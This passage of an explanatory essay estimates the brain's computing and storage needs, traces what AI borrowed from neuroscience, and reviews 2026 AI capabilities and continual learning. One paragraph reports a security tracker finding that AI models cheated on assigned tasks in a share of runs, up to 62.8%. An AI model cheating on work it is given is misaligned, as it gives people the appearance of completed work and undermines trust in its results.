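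There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could do the same job. Their network also predicts every spike to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether the brain's work depends on such precision. And a system that takes a lot of computing to predict need not be doing anything equally useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing directly whether neurons use this much computing capacity, by teaching a single neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that they do.

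Another reason for doubt is that dendrites form a tree, so each input feeds into only one branch at a time. This limits how much extra computing the branches can do. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each application of the firing rule takes 10. A neuron that adds up all its inputs and applies the rule once needs 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a rule of their own before passing on the result, the total is 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be 12,010, about 12 times the original. The argument is weaker if the model has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives.

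### Why simulating the parts costs more

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors on a digital chip, and simulating those transistors would take thousands of operations, although the answer can be computed in one. The difference is larger for a whole chip. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 graphics chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. It performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, but allowing one operation per transistor per cycle would put the computing needed to match it at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, some 200,000 times too high.

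A brain simulation might update every synapse each millisecond, even though each synapse receives a spike about once a second or less. With 10^15 synapses, this takes 10^18 FLOP/s at one operation per update, or 10^19 at ten. Storing one to three bytes per synapse takes 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does.

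Simulating the brain in more detail takes far more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that a model of the brain as a network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, one that includes the cell's chemistry 10^25, and one that includes the random behaviour of individual molecules 10^43. These figures matter for emulation because nobody knows which details an emulation can omit. They are of little use in estimating the computing needed by a system that only has to match what people can do.

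Even the mechanistic range may be too high for that purpose. Thousands of neighbouring neurons often vary together in ways that about ten numbers can describe, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain needs many of them to represent one thing dependably. A digital computer would not need this redundancy. But a model that leaves out too much will not work, however much computing power it has.

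### How much a brain can store

In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, where stronger synapses are larger. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. These two have had nearly the same history of activity, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The two synapses in each pair were almost identical in size, although synapses in general vary greatly. At that precision, at least 26 sizes can be distinguished across the full range, which corresponds to about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26).

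In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues revisited this kind of measurement with a different statistical method and found 24 distinguishable sizes, which correspond to between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. Carlsmith cites much lower estimates from other researchers, some as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse.

With 4.7 bits at each of 10^14 synapses, the total is

10^14 × 4.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, or 59 terabytes

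Using 4.1 bits lowers this estimate only to 51 terabytes, while using 10^15 synapses raises it to 590 terabytes. The estimate therefore depends far more on the uncertain number of synapses than on the revised number of bits.

This estimate counts the strengths of synapses but leaves out which neurons they connect. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of the neuron each synapse connects to would add about 450 terabytes, far more than the strengths take up. A more efficient code could shorten the list, since most connections follow patterns. The estimate also leaves out differences in how easily each neuron fires, and it depends on synapses everywhere being like those in one part of a rat's hippocampus.

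Storage capacity is also different from the amount a person remembers. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult has retained about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, based on experiments on how fast people learn and forget. His method could easily have missed a lot, such as skills, but the true figure would have to be nearly 500,000 times his estimate to reach 59 terabytes. An AI system needs to hold what people know, which may be much less than their synapses could hold.

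### Chips, data centres and 20 watts

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and provided 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 of the 16-bit operations common in AI per second, and newer chips are faster. One H100 therefore matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and 100 of them reach the top of the main range. The data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 had 100,000 H100s, which together provide about 10^20 FLOP/s, so ten data centres of that size would reach 10^21.

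Memory is a tighter constraint. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 59 terabytes takes about 740 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. Three large hard drives could also store 59 terabytes, but reading it all once would take most of a day. A simulation that needs 3 petabytes would fill the fast memory of 37,500 chips.

These totals also assume that every chip runs at full speed, which rarely happens in large simulations. The supercomputer Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, yet its simulation of a mouse cortex ran about 32 times slower than real time.

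Whether the brain is more efficient than a chip depends on how much computing the brain does. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one H100 can do, the brain is 35 times as efficient. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the chips would need 70 kilowatts, and the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient. But at 10^13 FLOP/s, the work would account for only about 7 watts of the chip's power, and the chip would be more efficient than the brain. Until someone knows which estimate is right, the brain's 20 watts can't prove that computers are the wrong approach, as people often claim. Using more power would also make a machine more expensive to run but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

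Hardware that can run a human-level system may also not be enough to create one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Knowing the brain's FLOP/s is not enough to work out how much training human-level AI would need.

### If memories are stored inside cells

All the storage figures so far assume that memories are stored in synapses. Some experiments on ferrets and sea slugs suggest that molecules inside neurons store some of them. How much the figures would change depends on how much information each neuron holds in this way.

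The ferrets' neurons learned a single time interval. Storing one 32-bit number in every neuron of a human brain would add only about 0.3 terabytes to the total. A far more generous assumption is that neurons store information in the chemical marks on their DNA. The most common kind of mark attaches mainly at about 28 million places in the human genome. With one bit at each place, a neuron could store 3.5 megabytes, and 86 billion neurons could store 300 petabytes, about 5,000 times the estimate for synapses. This figure is surely too high, because many of these marks help determine a cell's type and so cannot be free to record experiences.

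Computing need not rise in proportion to the amount of information stored, because stored information requires operations only when something reads or changes it. Chemical processes in cells are mostly slow, and biologists describe a gene that switches on within minutes as rapid. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla suggested that a neuron's chemistry performs about a million computations per second, or roughly 10^17 per second for the whole brain. Adding that figure would rule out the low end of Carlsmith's range but only about double the high end.

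| Assumption | Storage | FLOP/s | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse strengths only | 59 terabytes | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1 to 100 |
| DNA marks as well, with Bhalla's rate | 300 petabytes | About 10^17 | 100 to 200 |
| Each protein works as a processor | No estimate | 10^21 | 1 million |
| A simulation must follow single molecules | No estimate | 10^43 | 10^28 |

Existing data centres could easily do the arithmetic in the second row. They could also store 300 petabytes on about 12,500 large hard drives, but the drives would be fast enough only if the brain reads most of its molecular memory rarely. The computing in the third row, which uses an estimate by the philosopher Paul Thagard, would take about ten data centres like xAI's first. Nobody knows how to build a computer that could do the computing in the last row.

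Molecular memory would make brain emulation infeasible only if a model had to simulate the molecules rather than just record what they store. The higher estimates would matter for a system trained on data only if some human ability depends on a large molecular memory. The abilities that experimenters have so far linked to storage inside cells, such as timing a blink, need very little memory.

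## How current AI systems were built and what they can do

If the claim that we must understand the brain before building human-level intelligence were right, computing power alone would not be enough. We can test that claim against more than eighty years of AI history, because AI's builders left a record of what they knew about the brain at each step and how far they got.

### What AI took from neuroscience

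The artificial neuron came directly from neuroscience. By 1943, physiologists knew that spikes are all-or-nothing and that synapses can excite or inhibit. That year, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts used those facts and very little else to describe a unit that either fires or stays silent. It fires if the number of excitatory inputs active at once reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is 2 and "A or B" if the threshold is 1. The model left out chemistry, firing rates and learning.

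McCulloch and Pitts's paper also influenced the digital computer. In 1945 von Neumann wrote a report on the design of an early computer, EDVAC, with a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently like a brain. Their paper was the only work he cited, according to The Transmitter.

Psychology contributed at least as much to networks that learn. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argues in Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain* that key advances came from psychologists who wanted to understand the human mind. They included Rosenblatt and David Rumelhart, who made backpropagation widely known in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Psychologists can study how people learn without knowing what happens at a synapse, so this part of the history gives little support to the objection from neuroscience.

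Convolutional networks, which engineers use mostly for pictures, were based more on the brain. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals bars and edges. Neurons they called simple cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells responded to such an edge anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from many simple cells. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modeled on simple and complex cells. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

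Engineers copied the arrangement but departed from the biology in one of the most useful features of convolutional networks, weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture. A 3 × 3 detector has 9 weights and fits into a picture of 28 × 28 pixels in 676 positions. If each position had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 529,984 weights. Neurons in the cortex can't share weights in this way, because each has its own synapses.

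With reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the algorithm came before the brain finding. Richard Sutton, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, published a method in 1988 that learns from the difference between expected and actual rewards:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the program predicts from a situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than predicted, and the program raises V(now).

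Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the program predicts no reward, so the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light alone raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which gives δ = 1 at the light. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, δ = −1.

AI research has given neuroscientists theories to test. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded monkey neurons that release the neurotransmitter dopamine. The neurons first responded to juice, later responded to the signal before it, and fell quiet when expected juice did not come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matched Sutton's method. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues studied dopamine neurons in mice and found signs of a newer learning method that AI researchers had developed three years earlier.

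The history of replay is less clear. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin had a learning program store its experiences and train on them again later. Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again during sleep. Theorists had suggested since the 1970s that the hippocampus stores experiences and later helps the cortex learn from them. DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, cited this biology in a 2015 *Nature* paper on a program that used replay to learn 49 Atari games.

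DeepMind's program kept its latest million experiences and trained on small random samples of them. This helps because successive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order can lose what it learned earlier. Without this replay, the program's score in *Breakout* fell from about 317 to about 10. The program used only the general idea of replay in the brain, because the hippocampus often replays events in sequence rather than at random.

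### The transformer

Most of today's language models use the transformer, which has the weakest connection to the brain of any of these designs. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador, who wants much more joint research between neuroscience and AI, called the transformer almost a counterexample to the idea that AI advances by borrowing from the brain.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its main operation is called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of other words to get scores, and turns the scores into weights:

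weight of word j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^score over all the words)

In the sentence "The dog slept because it was tired", suppose that for the word "it", "dog" scores 3, "slept" scores 1, and the other words score too low to matter much. The weights are then about 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "slept", so the network's new description of "it" comes mostly from the value for "dog". Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, and nobody has to give it a rule about pronouns.

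The practical reason for this design was speed. Earlier language networks read one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words in a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. "Attention" is a term from psychology, but the operation doesn't reproduce any known mechanism in the brain.

In 2022, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer is mathematically close to existing models of the hippocampus. This parallel may help neuroscientists, but it cannot have guided the transformer's design because it was discovered five years later. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, reports that biology inspired the foundation of modern AI, but many later advances have no clear biological parallel.

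### The dispute over citations

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to examine the relationship between neuroscience and AI in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026). He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

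Citations can miss a lot of influence, because engineers who use a convolutional layer today seldom cite Hubel and Wiesel. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists two commentaries that describe a stronger connection between neuroscience and AI than Duarte does. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. Such people include Hinton, who studied experimental psychology, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who wrote a doctoral thesis on memory and the hippocampus.

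The other commentary points to the rising number of AI papers that draw on neuroscience. That number can rise even while their share of the field falls: 2% of 10,000 papers is 200, while 5% of 1,000 is 50. The commentary also says that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. But a parallel counts as borrowing only if knowledge of the brain influenced the designers, and the transformer shows that it may not have.

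In The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discussed how neuroscience and AI have diverged. According to the interview, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and discoveries in neuroscience may still help AI in the long term. This is compatible with Duarte's findings, which concern what AI has used from neuroscience so far.

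### What AI systems could do by December 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A computer checked the proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported that month in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The committee also criticized how OpenAI had credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

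In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. This kind of work has usually taken experts years. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, although the properties Claude proved were often more limited.

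Forecasting is a useful test of AI systems because they can't have memorised answers that don't exist yet. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, their lead had been 20 points.

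There is equally good evidence of limits. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Some of that human involvement may reflect caution rather than AI's inability, but AI is still a long way from replacing the company's engineers. Anthropic's figures also show limits, though they are changing fast. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

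Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The rank measures how rich the curve's rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

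AI systems also don't always do the work people ask for. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An employer could hardly replace a competent person with a system that cheats in most runs, however good its best work is.

Some researchers see the main gap elsewhere. Nayebi (2026), in *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, a Stanford lecture, lists abilities that animals have and engineers have not yet successfully built into AI agents, including planning in the physical world, adapting movements to circumstances, and learning throughout life. The definition of human-level intelligence as cognitive work includes planning and lifelong learning but mostly excludes controlling a body. Memory is one of the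 areas where people still have clear advantages.

### What the record refutes and what it leaves open

OpenAI built a system that found a proof experts had sought for decades, even though nobody knows how a mathematician's brain finds one. This refutes the claim that machines cannot do hard intellectual work until neuroscientists explain how people do it. The unexplained chemistry of synapses is no stronger an objection, because the people who built these systems did not understand it either.

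AI got this far without the explanation of memory storage that it supposedly needs. It plausibly needed some neuroscience, since engineers might have taken much longer to develop neural networks without the work of McCulloch and Pitts or Hubel and Wiesel. However, the facts about neurons that engineers clearly used were known by 1962, eleven years before Bliss and Lømo reported long-term potentiation. Ideas about replay came later but did not depend on knowing how synapses store memories.

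It is harder to say whether the remaining abilities will come in the same way. Engineers can give systems clear feedback on formal proofs, code and forecasts, because computers can check proofs, programmers can test code, and forecasts can be compared with what happened. Much human work has no such check. A manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and may never find out whether another would have been better. Perhaps the brain has some way of learning from scarce, unclear feedback that engineers won't find without studying it. Duarte thinks artificial systems have yet to match the brain's efficiency and flexibility.

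No AI system can yet do the full range of human cognitive work, so the claim that human-level AI requires first understanding the brain has not been disproved. But its defenders now need to name an ability that depends on an undiscovered principle of the brain, and give a reason to think that more training won't produce it. Poor understanding of the brain is not a sufficient argument, because AI acquired its current abilities while the brain was poorly understood.

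### Whether trained networks come to resemble brains

Even if human-level AI needs the brain's principles, engineers might not have to learn them from neuroscientists. Training could lead networks to the same solutions that evolution and experience produced in brains. Researchers have tested this by comparing the activity inside trained networks with brain recordings from animals and people.

In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to sentences. They gave the models the same sentences and, for each model, fitted a formula that predicts the recordings from the activity of the model's units. They then tested the formula on sentences left out of the fitting. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in the responses to sentences. Models that were better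 at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

This is less impressive than it sounds because of the word "explainable". Brain recordings are noisy, so the researchers used how well some people's recordings predict another person's to estimate the best possible prediction, then scored each model relative to that estimate. If the limit is a correlation of 0.3, a model that reaches 0.3 scores 100%, although it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the recordings.

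Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2024. Brain signals change slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences in a passage are similar whatever the sentences say. Many earlier studies had split sentences at random, which often put one sentence in the fitting set and its neighbour in the test set. With these splits, a trivial measure that recorded only which sentences were close together in time predicted brain responses better than the language models did. The models may still share something with the brain, but high scores on such tests are poor evidence of it.

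Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested whether image-recognition networks and neurons in the brain can each be used to predict the other's responses. They recorded activity at 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects, in two macaques. The monkeys looked at 1,320 images of ten objects, such as bears, chairs and planes, and distinguished between pairs of objects. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that the networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well, but the neurons' responses failed to predict many features of the networks.

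A network can predict neurons' activity better than the neurons predict the network's if it responds to everything the neurons do and a good deal more. For example, if the neurons respond to shape and size, and the network also responds to fine texture, the neurons' activity can't predict how the network responds to texture. The method itself doesn't seem to be at fault, because each monkey's neurons predicted the other's. Larger networks predicted the neurons better, but the neurons predicted larger networks less well. Networks can therefore look more like a brain on the usual test, which measures how well they predict neurons, while using more features that the recorded neurons don't share.

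### The grid-cell dispute

Navigation is the clearest case where people disagree about whether training reproduces the brain's solution. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The cells probably help an animal keep track of its position as it moves.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although nobody had programmed them in. A program that used this network could find its way through virtual mazes and take shortcuts. Brains and networks seemed to have independently developed the same way of tracking position.

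Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022, after training more than 11,000 networks on the same kind of task. Many networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like patterns. The patterns depended on particular design choices, especially the form of the position signal used in training. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had in effect built the grid cells into their networks.

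Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that mathematical theory predicts which choices will produce grid cells, and that many of the 11,000 networks used choices that the theory predicts will not. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also confirms that the task alone is not enough to produce grid cells.

The networks without grid cells may be more interesting to someone building AI because they could still track their position. For this ability at least, a machine did not need the brain's solution. Schaeffer and colleagues' result weakens both the idea that training naturally rediscovers how brains work and the idea that it must do so to produce the same ability.

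### Foundation models of the brain

Engineers can also train networks directly on brain recordings. Researchers call a large network like this a foundation model if they can adapt it to many tasks. The Transmitter describes two examples. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. It can predict how new mice respond to new images. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain scans from what people see, hear and read. Its training data included more than 1,000 hours of scans.

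TRIBE v2's predictions are useful but far from exact. On the cleanest data, they correlate with a group's average response at about 0.4, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. The model still predicts a new group's average response better than most members' own scans do. When researchers ran classic experiments on the model instead of on people, it also roughly reproduced known brain specialisations, such as a region that responds to faces.

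These models work partly because brains have a lot in common. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that populations of neurons show collective patterns that are similar across individuals and often across related tasks. A network trained on data from many individuals can learn these patterns. But neuroscientists cannot tell in advance which tasks will share these patterns, so a model can succeed without anyone having a theory of why it works.

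In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton, who worked on the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault, who examined the fly demonstrations, debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain. Several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Serre and Pavlick (2025) had raised the same question in *From Prediction to Understanding*. Neuroscientists might not understand even a perfect model of the visual cortex, but they could run millions of experiments on it. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, favours using AI models this way, much as biologists use mice.

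One recent result suggests that a model built to predict brain activity can also help explain it, though so far only for part of one visual area. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a large model to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to natural images, then shrank it to about a thousandth of its size. Cowley's institution, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), says the small model was simple enough to analyse. Its units detect basic features such as edges and colours, then combine them in different ways, and some end up responding strongly to dots.

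Brain recordings may also improve AI even if researchers don't know how the people recorded were reasoning. Finance.ua's *Дослідники використали активність людського мозку, щоб покращити логіку ШІ* describes work at Peking University and Tsinghua University that compared ten language models with brain scans of people solving logic problems. The researchers found a partial similarity, then used patterns from the scans to slightly adjust the models' internal activity. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points in some experiments.

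Brunton and Mineault also debated whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes everything the brain does, through constant feedback and the mechanics of limbs and muscles. It argues that both brain models and AI would benefit from including the body. If a brain model needs a body, neuroscientists have even more work to do than their recordings suggest. But the AI systems that proved theorems and verified software in 2026 had no bodies, so at least those abilities did not depend on finishing that work.

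## What human memory and learning do that AI systems lack

People usually keep getting better at a new job for months. An AI model given the same job keeps the same weights throughout, so it can improve only through its notes and the text in its context window. The objection from neuroscience is strongest here, because AI systems are bad at learning from long experience and neuroscientists cannot fully explain how people do it.

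### Where an AI system keeps information

When a user tells an AI assistant that her sister is allergic to nuts, the model's weights already hold general knowledge about allergies from training. The new sentence enters the context window as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer keeps the keys and values that attention needs for each token, so the model can take the allergy into account when it suggests a menu. The weights don't change, so the model loses the fact when the conversation ends, unless the software around it has saved a note. The software can then find the note next time and put it back into the context window.

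When a task's text no longer fits in the context window, the software usually replaces the older text with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. The model can no longer use anything the summary leaves out, unless it was also saved in a note.

| Store | When it changes | Closest human memory | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In training | Facts and skills | People keep adding to theirs |
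| Context window | With every token | Working memory | Far larger, but temporary |
| Notes and databases | When the system writes to them | Episodic memory, or a diary | Useful only if the system writes down and finds the right things |

The context windows of leading models typically hold about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, while a person's working memory holds a few items. In Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues' *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Terrence Sejnowski describes an intermediate "long-term working memory" that keeps a person's train of thought going for hours. A child with absence epilepsy may stare blankly for five to ten seconds while abnormal activity sweeps across the cortex, and then carry on with the conversation. Sejnowski suggests that temporary changes in synapses preserve the train of thought,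 but nobody knows the mechanism. Engineers got a similar result in language models without understanding how the brain does it, by keeping the text of the conversation in the context window.

Notes are a weaker substitute for long-term memory. Digital Trends' *Your AI Saves Your Details. It Still Doesn’t Remember You* describes an assistant that remembers that Julie approved a budget but misses that she has since changed roles. Each note was true when the assistant saved it, but together they give a false picture of the present.

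Companies are trying to give AI systems skills through written procedures. In *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Shivam describes a Microsoft system that saves successful ways of carrying out tasks so that AI agents can reuse them. A person can't learn to ride a bicycle from a manual, but much office work is easier to write down, and a model can follow long instructions exactly.

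### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that trains only on new material often loses what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This complicates the obvious way to make a model learn from its work, which is to keep training it.

A single unit is enough to show why. Suppose it is trained to classify birds by whether they can fly. One input, "bird", is 1 for every bird, and each species has its own input, which is 1 only for that species. The output is the weighted sum of the inputs, and the correct output is 1 for a bird that flies and −1 for one that doesn't. All the weights start at 0, and the unit is trained on one example of each species. With the simple training rule described earlier and a step size of 0.5, each example adds half the error to the weights of the two inputs that are 1.

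| Lesson | Weight for "bird" | Weight for the species in the lesson | Output for a robin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins fly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Penguins don't | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ostriches don't | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

After two lessons on flightless birds, the unit wrongly answers that robins can't fly, although neither lesson mentioned robins. The error comes from the weight that all birds share. That weight is also useful, because after the first lesson it would have made the unit predict correctly that sparrows fly.

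Mixing the lessons solves the problem. If the unit goes through all three species repeatedly, its weights settle at −0.25 for "bird", 1.25 for "robin", and −0.75 for each of the other two, and every answer is right.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly based a theory of memory on this in their 1995 paper, *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. When they taught a network about penguins alone, its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed the penguin with familiar examples, the network learned about it more slowly but kept what it already knew.

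They proposed that the brain avoids forgetting by having two learning systems, a fast one in the hippocampus and a slow one in the cortex. The hippocampus stores an experience immediately, in small groups of cells that overlap little, so a new memory hardly disturbs the old ones. It then replays the experience many times, mixed with others, and the cortex changes slightly with each replay.

The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus on both sides in a 1953 operation. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he formed almost no new memories of events. A language model without notes is similarly limited, and in one way more so, because Molaison could still improve at new skills, such as drawing while looking in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising.

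This theory describes what each system does but not how synapses store anything, and engineers can use it without knowing that. For example, DeepMind's Atari program avoided some forgetting by replaying old experiences. This is harder for a large language model because its old material runs to trillions of words.

### Attempts at continual learning

Continual learning means learning new things over a long period without losing old ones. One approach is to protect the weights that matter most. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a method that adds a penalty to the error on a new task:

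total error = error on new task + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the bird example, holding the "bird" weight at 0.5 would push the "penguin" weight to −1.5, and the answer for robins would stay right. But every protected weight leaves less room for learning something else.

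Another idea is to let different parts of a network learn at different speeds. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google built a model in which some parts change quickly to suit the current text, while others change slowly and keep information for longer. The model did better than ordinary transformers of similar size on standard language tests, but those tests don't measure whether a system can learn a job over several months. Fellous and colleagues recommend a similar range of speeds, and an equivalent of the brain's chemical signals to control when the system learns.

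Google researchers have also tried giving a model a form of sleep, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While "awake", the model keeps new information in a short-term store. At intervals it stops taking input and trains small additional modules on that information, without changing its existing weights. It then "dreams", generating its own practice material. TGRT Haber's *Yapay zekâda yeni dönem* reports that the researchers tested the method on languages with little training data, such as Manchu and Kalamang.

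Richard Sutton, whose learning method turned out to match the behaviour of dopamine neurons, thinks catastrophic forgetting is close to solved. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units. The best-known published evidence for the algorithm, however, shows that it prevents a different problem, in which networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Preserving old knowledge in a large language model is a further step.

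### How well AI systems remember and learn now

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two models on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability was worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
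| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled in two years, but the score for long-term storage stayed at zero. In a typical storage test, the system had to recall the name of someone it had "met" the day before. Both models lost points on retrieval because they often made things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores only for these two models, so the systems of late 2026 have no official score. Those systems would also be hard to score, because one that keeps good notes could pass many of the storage tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searches as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability.

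Human-level intelligence, as defined here, depends on whether the system can do the work, so such workarounds can count. People also rely on diaries and files. The stronger objection is that workarounds may fail on long jobs. With ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would fill a 750,000-word context window in 25 days.

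Over shorter periods, better handling of memory can greatly improve performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games in which a system has to carry what it learns from one level to the next. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that earlier leading models scored about 1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which improved its memory. But Forrester notes that the learning disappears when the run ends.

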